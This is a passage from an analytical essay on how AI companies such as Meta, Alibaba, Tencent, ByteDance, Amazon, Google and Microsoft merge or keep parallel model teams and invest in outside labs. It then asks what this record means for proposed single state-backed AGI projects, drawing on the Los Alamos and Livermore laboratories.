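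That arrangement ended after Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025 to a poor reception. In May, Cox split the product group into an AI products team and AGI Foundations, which would develop Llama, as Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported. FAIR stayed separate. Cox told staff he wanted to give each group more ownership and reduce the dependencies between them, according to Maginative's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus*.

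Five weeks later Zuckerberg changed the structure again. He put the products, foundations and FAIR teams into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Alexandr Wang its head. Wang had run Scale AI, a data-labelling company in which Meta had just invested $14.3bn. The memo about these changes, which Fortune (2025) obtained, also announced a new lab to develop the next generation of models. AGI Foundations and the new lab therefore both had a claim to build Meta's main model.

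The overlap lasted less than two months. In August Wang divided the organisation into four groups: research (FAIR), products, infrastructure and TBD Lab (Chang and Wang, *Meta restructures AI lab into four units, eyes potential job cuts*). AGI Foundations was not among them. TBD Lab, which Wang led himself, got the large language models, including Llama. Capital Brief headed its report, *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring*, "Fourth reboot".

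Zuckerberg seems to have used a second team to replace the first rather than compete with it. The new lab took over the work of AGI Foundations before it had time to beat that team at anything. An owner that has lost faith in its only team may find replacing it easier than repairing it. For a few weeks, the replacement looks the same on an organisation chart as Nelson's deliberate duplication.

In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from Superintelligence Labs but spared TBD Lab. Wang's reason, quoted in Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025), was that a smaller team needs fewer conversations to reach a decision. Kavukcuoglu made the same argument for focus, but Meta no longer had overlapping teams when it made these cuts.

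Limited compute can't be the whole explanation at Meta. In *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, published in July 2026, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) called Meta's expansion the most aggressive growth in compute they had ever seen. Meta could probably also have afforded a second team of respectable size, but there is no public sign that it started one.

### Alibaba

Alibaba had two teams making video models. Tongyi Lab, its main AI research group, builds the Qwen language models and the Wan video models. Future Life Lab belonged to Taobao and Tmall Group, the shopping business, and built a video generator named Happy Horse. In November 2025 Alibaba brought back Zhang Di to run Future Life Lab. He had led development of Kling, a successful video model from Alibaba's competitor Kuaishou.

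In June 2026 Alibaba merged the two teams into a new unit, Token Foundry, led by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. DIGITIMES Asia's *Alibaba puts CEO directly in charge of new unit* suggests that the change could reduce overlapping work on video and help Alibaba coordinate its people and compute, but notes that the company hasn't publicly given that reason.

Alibaba put a strong new leader in charge of a second video team when outside competition was already fierce, and ended the arrangement about seven months later. Seven months is too short for several generations of models, which fits the claim about rivals. But strengthening Future Life Lab doesn't fit that claim, since the competition was already known in November 2025. Possibly the shopping business could hire and spend without asking Tongyi Lab, and nobody decided whether to have two video teams until both had models to release.

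Not all of Alibaba's reorganisations in 2026 were mergers of rival teams. The changes began in early March, when Lin Junyang, who led the Qwen models, resigned along with three of his team. Within days, Alibaba told staff that Eddie Wu and two technology chiefs would coordinate a task force on foundation models, the large general models that a company builds its products on. Reuters' *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026) reports that they would draw on resources from the whole group.

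On 16 March, Alibaba formed Alibaba Token Hub, a business group that combined Tongyi Lab with four other units. According to TMTPost's *Alibaba Aims to Become a “Token Factory” in the AI Agent Era*, its purpose was to end internal "warlordism". The article compares Tongyi Lab to a power plant, the business selling model access to a grid, and the Qwen and Wukong applications to appliances. Better models from Tongyi Lab wouldn't make the business that sells access to them redundant, so these weren't parallel teams, however badly they got on.

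In April Alibaba promoted Tongyi Lab to a business unit and set up a technology committee under Eddie Wu, as CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026) reported. Token Foundry followed two months later, when Zhou Jingren, who had led Tongyi Lab, became Alibaba's chief scientist and head of a new research institute for frontier AI. If the institute trains its own large models, Alibaba will again have a second team, started in the same reorganization that ended the previous one.

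### Tencent

Tencent's managers have often let several teams build the same product and backed whichever did best. The Chinese press calls this horse racing. Its best-known winner is WeChat. In late 2010, after the phone maker Xiaomi had released a messaging app, several Tencent teams were building similar apps. One was a small group in Guangzhou, led by Allen Zhang, that worked mainly on an email service. Tencent released the group's app in January 2011, and it became the most widely used messaging app in China.

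WeChat met Nelson's conditions well, because a small team could finish a first version in a couple of months and users could then show which app they preferred. A second team can also be worth having because it is willing to take customers from the first. Tencent already owned QQ, the leading messaging service on Chinese computers, and the people responsible for QQ had reason to be careful about replacing it, but Zhang's group did not.

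Having internal teams compete costs much more when they are building large models, and Tencent has been combining its AI teams. In December 2025 it created new departments for AI infrastructure and data, and made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist and head of language models, according to Pandaily's *Tencent Steps Up Core AI Push* (2025). In March 2026 it disbanded AI Lab, which it had set up in 2016, and moved some of the staff to Hunyuan, its main family of models. Caixin Global's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026) describes the move as an attempt to sharpen the company's focus.

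Then in July Tencent merged Hunyuan's language department with its multimodal department, which made images, video, speech and 3D scenes. It had created both departments only in the first half of 2025. *腾讯再调内部AI架构* (黄, 2026) reports that Tencent wanted to improve efficiency and coordination, and to see how capable a single model that handles every kind of data could become.

Tencent's two departments did different work when companies built separate models for language and video. With a perfect language model, Tencent would still have needed a video generator. Once a company wants one model that handles everything, both departments are working towards the same product. Google's Veo and Gemini Omni are converging in the same way, as consumer Windows and Windows NT did when memory got cheaper. The merger therefore came when the departments were about to become parallel teams.

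Tencent was also behind. Wu and Li (2026), in *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan’s Multimodal AI Team, Source Says*, mention criticism that it lagged Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance. Its latest video generator, from November 2025, couldn't produce matching sound, which Alibaba, ByteDance and Kling could do by 2026. Yao rejected the criticism and called AI a long-term game.

So far Tencent's path resembles Google's, three years later. But in March 2026, eight days before the notice disbanding AI Lab, the Chinese outlet 36Kr reported that the WeChat division was developing an independent model. According to CnTechPost's *Tencent plans to launch AI model and agent for WeChat in 2026* (2026), the model already had its basic abilities and would connect the small programs that run inside WeChat so that an AI agent could use them for customers.

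The project grew after the July merger. In August, *消息称腾讯混元徐灿转岗微信WeLM* (杨, 2026) reported that Xu Can, a senior Hunyuan researcher who had led part of its post-training before Yao took over, had moved to WeLM, WeChat's model team. Later that month, *腾讯“赛马”走到大模型十字路口* (时代财经, 2026) reported that WeChat's AI team was hiring for every stage of model development, from data and pre-training to reinforcement learning and evaluation. Its headline called this "horse racing" at a crossroads, and its summary warned that dispersion is itself a risk.

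WeLM meets part of the definition of a frontier team because it does its own pre-training, with its own recipe and training runs. It is unclear whether its models are close to the frontier. WeChat has about 1.4 billion users, so it needs a model that is cheap to run, and WeLM's job advertisements included work on this. If WeLM gets only a tenth of Tencent's compute, it is probably too far behind to count as a frontier team.

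Hunyuan is also behind the frontier. When Tencent released Hy4 in November 2026, it said the model was among the strongest with downloadable weights but still far behind the best closed models, according to 联合早报's *腾讯混元发布新一代大语言模型Hy4*. By the earlier arithmetic, a company that far behind should put all its chips into one team. Tencent hasn't done so, perhaps because control matters more to it than the chips. WeChat's managers may not want their most important new feature to depend on another division's schedule, and managers of a business that size can usually get their way.

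More money may also have made the second team easier to tolerate. CIW's *Tencent’s AI gamble runs through WeChat* puts Tencent's capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 at 31.9bn yuan, about 42% of its operating profit on the company's preferred measure. Wu and Li report that spending in the second quarter was nearly three times the figure a year earlier. Birkinshaw and Lingblad's work suggests a different cause, because they expected overlap in firms whose divisions make their own decisions.

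Tencent is the best counterexample among these companies, but it is a recent one. By November 2026, WeLM had been public knowledge for only eight months, whereas the claim allows an owner two or three years. If WeChat is still pre-training its own large models in 2028, and they are close to Hunyuan's in ability, the claim will be hard to defend.

### ByteDance and Amazon

In 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, TikTok's owner ByteDance founded Seed, a single department for its work on large models. Seed builds the models behind Doubao, ByteDance's popular Chinese chatbot. In February 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, who had worked at Google for 17 years and contributed to Gemini.

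The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure* reported that several Seed leaders, including Li Hang, director of ByteDance's older AI Lab, would report to Wu instead of Seed's head, Zhu Wenjia. Wu and Zhu both reported to ByteDance's chief executive. Pandaily's *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department “Seed”, Yonghui Wu Becomes New Head* describes Wu as Zhu's replacement, but ByteDance told the outlet that Wu would focus on basic research and Zhu on applications.

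There is little evidence that the two leaders with direct access to the chief executive ended up with separate model teams, though they easily could have. Osawa and Liu, in *ByteDance’s Global AI Ambition Runs Into Obstacles*, found several teams inside Seed working on versions of its models for markets outside China. Those teams could be rivals, but they could just as well be dividing one job between them.

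Seed moved further towards a single pipeline in a 2026 reorganisation. It merged the separate groups that prepared pre-training data for text, programming, images and speech, so that they would supply one model that handles all these kinds of data, according to a report carried by Webull. The heads of the four new departments all report to Wu Yonghui.

Two of those departments do similar work, one refining models for business tasks and the other for conversation. Both start from the same pre-trained models, so neither is a frontier team. TechNode mentions separate reports that ByteDance was discussing an early-stage plan for a model with more than five trillion parameters.

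ByteDance also broke up Feishu, its workplace software business, in July. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the product staff joined the Doubao team and the sales staff joined the cloud business. That brought related products together, but Feishu's staff weren't training a competing model.

Amazon's history is similar but less well documented. From 2023, Rohit Prasad, previously head scientist of the Alexa voice assistant, led the AGI team that built the Nova models. Fortune (2025) reported in *Amazon Shakes Up Its AI Leadership* that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, announced on 17 December 2025 that Prasad would leave. Peter DeSantis, a longtime cloud executive, took over a new organisation that combines work on AI models, custom chips and quantum computing.

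GeekWire adds that Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher Amazon hired in 2024, would lead frontier model research within the AGI organisation. These groups were not rivals. A chip team and a model team need each other, and putting them under one executive might make it easier to design chips and models that suit each other. According to CRN's *Amazon CEO Says New AI Leader Has ‘Unified Focus’*, Jassy credited Prasad's organisation, which had a single chain of command, with 12 foundation models in two years.

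Amazon had AI groups in both its Alexa and cloud businesses before 2023, but the reports of the 2025 change don't show whether they were trying to build the same model, so Amazon is weak evidence about what happens when a company has two frontier teams. Amazon and ByteDance may have learned from Google's example, or they may have started serious work on large models late enough that one team was the obvious choice.

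### Counting the cases

The table separates overlapping work from reorganisations that combined different jobs.

| Owner | Teams that overlapped | What came before the change | Structure afterwards | Latest reported position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022–23 | OPT and LLaMA groups in FAIR | Dispute over compute, ChatGPT, LLaMA's release | Both groups worked on Llama 2 | Later reorganisations replaced this structure |
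| Meta, 2025 | AGI Foundations and a new model lab | Weak reception of Llama 4 | TBD Lab took over the main models | No second frontier team known by July |
| Alibaba | Tongyi's Wan team and Future Life Lab, in video | Both teams had models; pressure to make money from AI | Token Foundry, under the chief executive | One model unit and a new research institute |
| Tencent, Hunyuan | Language and multimodal departments, increasingly | Lag behind Chinese rivals | One department under Yao | Released Hy4 in November and planned a larger model |
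| Tencent, WeChat | Hunyuan and WeLM | No merger | Both continued | WeLM was still hiring in August |
| ByteDance | No clear case of two frontier teams | Competition from DeepSeek; Wu Yonghui's arrival | Seed, with most model work under Wu | One model department |
| Amazon | No clear case of two frontier teams | Prasad's departure | Models, chips and quantum computing under DeSantis | Structure announced in December 2025 |

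If Alibaba's video teams count, three pairs of teams either merged or had one team replace the other within about a year. Tencent's two Hunyuan departments are a partial case. One pair, at Tencent, continued. These cases support the claim, but only Meta's first case involved two groups that each finished training a large language model with its own recipe, and neither model matched the best at the time.

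All five companies faced strong competition throughout the period, so comparing them can't show what they would have done without it. IBM merged its computer lines while it dominated the market, and a monopolist with an enormous AI budget might merge its labs too. The companies also influenced one another, so their similar decisions provide less evidence than independent ones would. ByteDance hired a leader from Google and Tencent hired one from OpenAI, and such people may recreate the organisation they know.

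The count is also skewed because mergers are more likely to enter the public record than rival teams that continue. WeLM's growth, for example, became visible mainly through job advertisements and one researcher's transfer. If reporters notice nine in ten mergers but only three in ten pairs of teams that continue, ten of each will appear as nine mergers and three surviving pairs. Those rates are invented, but the record surely overrepresents mergers.

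Some apparent mergers are really cuts to exploratory research, made to strengthen one big model project. 覃 (2026), in *谷歌诺奖团队解散，大厂AI研究体系为何集体进入大洗牌？*, describes the AI research institutes of large Chinese companies as disappearing from view, and begins with a Western example, Google DeepMind's decision to break up the dedicated AlphaFold team and move many of its researchers to Gemini and coding. Tencent's AI Lab and, to a lesser degree, Meta's FAIR fit this pattern. Such cuts reduce the variety of research just as merging parallel teams does, but they don't show that two big model projects couldn't have coexisted.

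## Hedging by investing in outside AI labs

A company that no longer has two rival AI teams can still invest in an outside lab. Google, Microsoft and Amazon each own part of at least one outside lab whose models compete with their own. They may profit if the lab's value rises, use its models in their products, sell it computing power, or learn its plans early.

Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 and also paid $300m that year for its first stake in Anthropic, according to News Ghana's *Google Commits Up to US$40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). It ended the year with its own frontier lab and a small stake in another, though nothing public suggests that it meant the stake to replace its lab.

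### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft made a much earlier and larger bet of this kind. It invested $1bn in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers. Game Industry Library (2026), summarising a Microsoft filing, puts Microsoft's total commitment at $13bn, of which it had paid $11.7bn by the end of 2025, and its stake in OpenAI at about 27%.

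At first Microsoft was also building large language models itself. Its researchers published the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG in 2020, and the next year they and Nvidia built MT-NLG, one of the larger models that Chinchilla later beat. After ChatGPT's success Microsoft put OpenAI's models into its Bing search engine and its Copilot assistants, and its own researchers became better known for Phi, a family of small models. Microsoft never announced that it had chosen between the two efforts, but its product decisions had nearly that effect. (Some of its researchers may simply have found small models more interesting.)

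In March 2024 Microsoft started an in-house model group, Microsoft AI, led by Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder whom it hired along with most of the staff of his start-up, Inflection AI. The division previewed its first large language model, MAI-1, in August 2025. It was trained on about 15,000 Nvidia chips, far fewer than the leading labs were using by then. Suleyman later attributed the slow start to Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. Until the companies revised it in October 2025, he said, the contract stopped Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own and limited how large a model it could train. If he is right, Microsoft accepted limits on its own team as part of its deal with OpenAI.

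The companies revised the agreement again on 27 April 2026. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but other companies can now license them too. OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider, although its products will normally reach Microsoft's Azure first. It will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. That share is 20%, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a Financial Times report in the Irish Times.

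Microsoft also got rid of a clause that could have cut it off from OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built artificial general intelligence. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." But OpenAI is winding down the transfer of its frontier research to Microsoft, except where Microsoft needs it to sell products. Microsoft will still get the finished models but will learn less about how to build them.

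So far the investment has paid off best as a way to sell computing. Microsoft recorded $24.1bn of revenue from its dealings with OpenAI, including the revenue share, in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). That is about twice the cash it had invested by the previous December. But Microsoft doesn't disclose its profit margin on this revenue, OpenAI still owed it $6.0bn at the end of June, and some of the revenue is probably Microsoft's own investment coming back as payment for chips.

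The accounting return on the shares is less impressive. Microsoft's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), shows a net gain of $6.5bn from OpenAI after losses of $4.8bn and $1.5bn in the previous two years, for a total gain of $0.2bn over three years. Most of the $6.5bn came from OpenAI's corporate restructuring, not its profits. The Financial Times report, however, puts the stake's market value at $135bn, and at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation it would be worth nearly $200bn.

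The annual report also states that Microsoft's research and development does not depend materially on any single licence. Microsoft used the same sentence long before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence that the company could now manage without OpenAI.

In the spring of 2026 Microsoft told investors that its own models were generating images in Bing and PowerPoint, and that it was working towards using another to transcribe speech in Copilot and Teams. It stressed cost, reporting an early 67% gain in chip efficiency for the speech model. OpenAI also makes image and speech models, and the teams overlap in the sense that perfect, cheap versions from OpenAI would make Microsoft's redundant. But Microsoft can only choose whose models to use in its products. It can't stop OpenAI, merge it with Microsoft AI or give it a different job, so the two aren't parallel teams in the way Brain and DeepMind were.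 Image and speech models also don't make Microsoft AI a frontier team.

Microsoft has since hedged against OpenAI as well. It sells models from Anthropic, Mistral and xAI alongside OpenAI's, and it gained $3.2bn on a stake in Anthropic in the quarter to June, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*.

### Google, Anthropic and Jeff Dean's company

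Anthropic's Claude competes directly with Gemini. Google still agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $40bn more in Anthropic, according to *Google commits to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic*, a New York Times report carried by DT Next. It would pay $10bn at once, at a valuation of $350bn, and the rest if Anthropic met certain targets. Google also promised Anthropic five gigawatts of computing power from 2027, about enough electricity for every home in Minnesota.

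Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November at $83 each. Google bought another $10bn of stock in a private sale alongside the offering, which took its stake to 13.7%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Each dollar on the share price is worth about $1.8bn to Google, by the calculation in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, so at $83 the holding was worth roughly $150bn. The shares carry no votes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported that a company belonging to Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the voting power.

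Google's investment in Anthropic paid off while Gemini was months behind its rivals in mid-2026, largely in coding. Anthropic had concentrated its training on coding, and Mint's *$40 Billion from Google. $25 Billion from Amazon* credits that choice with setting the company apart. Two labs under Pichai might have shared the same weakness in coding, which Anthropic avoided with different managers and customers.

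The stake in Anthropic is small as insurance, however. In mid-November it was worth about 4% of Alphabet's market value, so Alphabet would gain only about 4% if Anthropic doubled in value. Alphabet could easily lose more than that if Anthropic doubled by taking customers from Gemini or Google's search engine. Google would have owned all of a second internal lab, including any business it took from the first.

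Google also earns money by supplying Anthropic, which trains and runs models on Google's TPU chips. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that, to sell more of these chips, Google has agreed to cover up to $44bn of lease payments on data centres it doesn't own, up from $6.5bn the previous September. The guarantees help get data centres built, so some of Anthropic's chips are additional and would not otherwise have gone to Gemini.

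In the short run, selling compute to outside labs conflicts with Google's own research. Tech Brew's *Google's AI godfathers are logging off*, citing CNBC, described Google researchers who were frustrated that the company was selling scarce compute to labs such as Anthropic while their own projects went short. In his memo, Dean had called it stupid to split Google's resources between teams. Three years after the merger, Google was splitting them again, this time with a competitor that paid for its share. Those payments can buy more chips later, but they don't help researchers who need chips now.

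When Dean left to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation (a company with a legal duty to consider the public good as well as profit), Pichai promised that Google would invest in it, be its cloud partner, and continue working with Dean and Ghemawat on a research framework for machine-learning systems. He did not say how large Google's stake would be. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures are also investing, according to Financial Express' *DeepMind leads Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat powered Google*.

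Discovery Loop plans to build AI systems that propose, run and evaluate thousands of experiments at once, according to NDTV's *Why Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean Is Leaving* (2026). Machine learning is one of the fields it wants to speed up, and Google DeepMind is also using AI systems to develop their successors, so the two could end up working on the same problem, even though Discovery Loop's plan is different from making a rival to Gemini.

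In 2021 Alphabet refused DeepMind a partial spin-out, but in 2026 it helped fund a new company led by Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain. Alphabet could keep DeepMind by refusing, but it couldn't stop Dean from leaving. Once he had decided to go, it could only choose whether to own part of his new company.

### Amazon

Amazon has stakes in two competing labs and also makes its own Nova models. By October 2026 it had invested $18bn in Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110bn with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon owned 14.7% of Anthropic after the public offering. It made much of the investment through notes that convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, and converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.8%. Amazon's shares, like Google's, have no votes.

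Amazon has also put $50bn into OpenAI for a stake of about 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Its cloud business can profit whichever lab customers prefer, and cloud marketplaces, including Amazon's, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The investments are partly a way to win customers for its data centres, and would make sense even if Amazon's own Nova were the best model in the world.

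### What competition authorities have said

Competition authorities have had to decide whether these investors control the labs, a question close to whether an outside lab counts as a second team. After examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI for more than a year, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI's policy but did not control it, so the authority had no power to review the partnership as a merger. It added that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

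Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had already declined to investigate the Anthropic deals. It found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, and that Anthropic's British business was too small for Amazon's deal to qualify. The second finding would probably not hold today, because Anthropic's revenue is much larger. The regulator did treat Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger, even though Microsoft had not bought the company, but it allowed the deal.

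In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published a study of the Microsoft, Google and Amazon partnerships with AI labs. They worried that the deals could make it harder for other developers to get compute and engineers, and make it costly for the labs to switch cloud providers. They also noted that the investors could see sensitive technical and business information that others could not, which is the kind of early warning an investor might want. Even without seeing a lab's research, a supplier that knows how many chips the lab has ordered for next year can guess how large its next model will be.

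In November 2024, government lawyers in the antitrust case over Google's search engine asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected, and in March 2025 the lawyers dropped the demand and asked only that Google give notice of future AI investments.

### An outside stake against an inside team

The table compares a second team inside the company with Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and Google's stake in Anthropic on the points that matter most to an owner.

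| | Second team inside | Microsoft's stake in OpenAI | Google's stake in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the compute | The owner | Microsoft supplies much of it; OpenAI can buy elsewhere | Google sells some of it; Anthropic also rents from Amazon and others |
| Are results shared? | As much as the owner wants | Finished models until 2032, less and less research | Google can resell Claude, with no known right to the recipe |
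| Who can stop the work | The owner | OpenAI's board | Anthropic's board and founders |
| Does it survive the owner's reorganisation? | Often not | Yes, while the contract lasts | Yes, unless Google sells |

The biggest advantage of an outside lab is compute. Inside teams share their owner's limited pool of chips, and a team with half of them falls months behind, but Anthropic can raise its own money and rent from several suppliers. Google pays for a minority of the effort and doesn't have to decide each year whether Gemini needs the chips more. But it can't take back chips promised under contract, even if Gemini badly needs them.

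An inside team should be better at sharing results than an outside lab, but Brain and DeepMind published conflicting recipes in 2022, which suggests that the advantage may be smaller than it looks. Microsoft's licence gave it more practical use of OpenAI's best models in 2023 than one Google lab seems to have had of the other's findings in 2022.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and told Microsoft only shortly before the public. Microsoft's stake gave it no power to reverse the decision, so it offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. Because the staff were willing to leave, the offer put pressure on the board, which reinstated Altman within days. An investor's lack of control also has a benefit, since its managers can't shut down an outside lab's work to protect their own. Shockley could bar Bardeen from working on a rival transistor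 because they had the same employer, but nobody at Google can shut down Claude for outperforming Gemini.

A stake adds a second attempt only if the lab would not have made that attempt without it. Microsoft's money in 2019 very likely let OpenAI train models that it couldn't otherwise have afforded. By 2026 Anthropic had plenty of investors, and Google's $10bn in November mostly changed who would profit from an attempt that somebody else would have paid for. The outside attempt is happening anyway, which by Sah and Stiglitz's reasoning is another reason not to run a second team in-house.

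Investments in outside labs outlast reorganisations. Google's stake in Anthropic kept growing while Google merged its own labs, moved its remaining model builders into the merged lab and changed that lab's leader. But the investor's terms tend to get worse as the outside lab gets stronger. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider when OpenAI needed $1bn, but had lost that position by the time OpenAI could raise $122bn in a single round. An inside team can't renegotiate in this way, although its best researchers can threaten to leave, and several of Google's did leave in 2026.

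## What the corporate record means for a single state-backed AI project

Some people want governments to put frontier AI development into a single project, run by one country or several. Whoever ran it would have to decide, as Alphabet did in 2023, whether to pay for a second team. Companies have mostly decided against it, but a government might not. For more than seventy years, the United States has paid for two laboratories to design its nuclear weapons.

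### Three plans for one project

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very powerful AI, examined whether all Western efforts to build AGI should be merged. A merged project would have all the West's compute and no Western competitor pushing it to rush, but it would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. Forethought tentatively opposed the merger, mostly because the project would have too much power.

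Forethought doesn't think the rising cost of training makes a single project inevitable. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. (That argument is about money, whereas Alphabet's immediate shortage was of chips.)

The essay has little on competition inside the project. Forethought expects there could be "some racing between teams within a single project", and gives this as a reason a merger might reduce racing less than people hope. It treats internal rivalry as a remaining danger and doesn't count on it to produce better ideas. One safer design it suggests would limit the project to pre-training and safety testing, while private companies refine its models and compete to sell them. That would leave one frontier team and keep competition at the stage where trials are cheap.

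Forethought also warns that arrangements of this kind would depend on the project's own policy. A company with competitors has to sell good products to survive, but a project without competitors could abandon its own rules. It could also abandon a promise to keep two teams.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out a more detailed plan, modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project, which would pay "a company or companies" to develop AGI. So companies would compete for the contract, but the plan leaves open whether two of them would then work side by side.

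The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Forethought's overview, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), describes this as letting the US run things day to day. Forethought doesn't currently plan to take the work further.

The third plan borrows from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments jointly fund. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, proposed a European institution costing €30bn to €35bn over its first three years, including about €25bn for data centres. They want it to pursue "parallel moonshots" and would be satisfied if only about a tenth of its research programmes met their goals.

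Most of the moonshots attempt different things, such as understanding what happens inside AI models, discovering new materials and designing chips that use less energy. They resemble what Nelson advised, but they aren't parallel teams, because if one succeeded completely, the others would still be useful. Petropoulos and colleagues would have in-house teams scale up large models, because that work needs close, long-term collaboration, and they don't propose setting two such teams against each other.

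The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, expects variety in research to disappear unless somebody protects it. Its plan reserves at least 25% of spending on compute and staff for foundational research, since money might otherwise shift towards work that produces quick results. The think tank has since suggested that RAISE, a European Union initiative for AI in science, could become the proposed institution's research hub.

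### How such a project would differ from Alphabet

Alphabet merged its labs when OpenAI was publicly ahead of it. Under the Intelsat plan, no other lab in a member country could legally train a frontier model. Sah and Stiglitz reasoned that outside projects take the place of internal ones, so a second internal team should be more worthwhile under this plan. Splitting the compute would also do less harm, because a delay of a few months would matter less. Forethought wants a temporary monopoly so that the project has time to slow down, though it would prefer to choose when.

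Duplicate teams are therefore only somewhat more likely to last when their owner has no outside rivals. An owner in no hurry can save money by trying one recipe and then the other, and IBM abolished its separate computer lines while it dominated the market. A Western project might not have time to do this anyway. Forethought's 2024 essay predicts that China would probably respond to centralisation by speeding up. In that case, the project would be in as much of a hurry as Google was.

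The effect of political budgets depends on how politicians write them. A legislature can give a second laboratory its own money and chips, so that it takes nothing from the first. This would avoid the fixed pool that makes two half-size teams a poor choice under the two-team rule. CERN's members commit their contributions for at least seven years, and Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a similar commitment for AI. Seven years of secure funding would let a second team keep working after several bad models, much as money from telephone bills protected research at Bell Labs.

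If a state-backed project divides one budget internally, duplicate teams are less likely to last than at Alphabet, because the budget would be smaller. The CERN plan comes to roughly €10bn to €12bn a year, less than a tenth of Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026. One team would struggle to reach the frontier on that, and two almost certainly wouldn't reach it. Duplicate teams would also be an easy target for legislators looking for waste.

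Teams are easier to close when their staff have few alternatives. A manager who merges two labs in a competitive market has to expect some researchers to leave for competitors, as some of Meta's did after LLaMA. If frontier training were illegal elsewhere in the country, researchers could move abroad or into other work, but they couldn't take their ideas to a domestic competitor, so the manager would risk less by merging teams. However, researchers who lose an argument and can't leave may lobby for a laboratory of their own, which is how Livermore began.

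Duplicate teams are more likely to last when several governments are in charge, though perhaps for bad reasons. Each government wants some of the work at home. Petropoulos and colleagues worry that countries with influence over programme funding would favour their own industries. In the Intelsat plan, choosing which company develops AGI requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so any four of the nine founders could block the choice. Hiring two companies would be an obvious compromise, but governments would then be picking teams by nationality, and two teams using the same technical approach in different countries protect the owner against very little.

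### Los Alamos and Livermore

The weapons laboratories are the best counterexample to the claim that an owner facing a strong rival won't keep two frontier teams. The rival was the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, much sooner than Western experts had expected. North Korea invaded the South less than a year later. The physicists Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller then argued for a second weapons laboratory to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022).

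Teller had been the main advocate of the hydrogen bomb at wartime Los Alamos, and he kept pressing for it after moving to the University of Chicago, without much success. Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory* (1998) recounts how he and his allies lobbied the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme and was reluctant to pay for another laboratory. Air Force support in late 1951 helped them. Livermore opened on 2 September 1952 with a staff of 123 and a first-year budget of $600,000.

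Livermore's main job at first was to build instruments for Los Alamos's hydrogen bomb tests, although the congressional committee on atomic energy hoped that it would propose broader research. It soon began designing weapons of its own. Its first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, and its first successes came in 1955, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). A company that had compared the two laboratories after two years would have closed Livermore, and Meta and Alibaba compared their teams in less time than that.

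The two laboratories had the same mission, but Livermore's charter was to pursue designs that were deliberately different from those at Los Alamos. *Warhead politics*, an MIT thesis on the laboratories' joint history, attributes their different strategies partly to an informal rule against duplication, combined with Congress's support for competition and Livermore's position as the "second lab". Each laboratory also had its own partner for the non-nuclear parts of a weapon, because Sandia, a third laboratory, set up a branch next to Livermore that became operational in 1956. Staff there took pride in designing systems differently from their colleagues in New Mexico.

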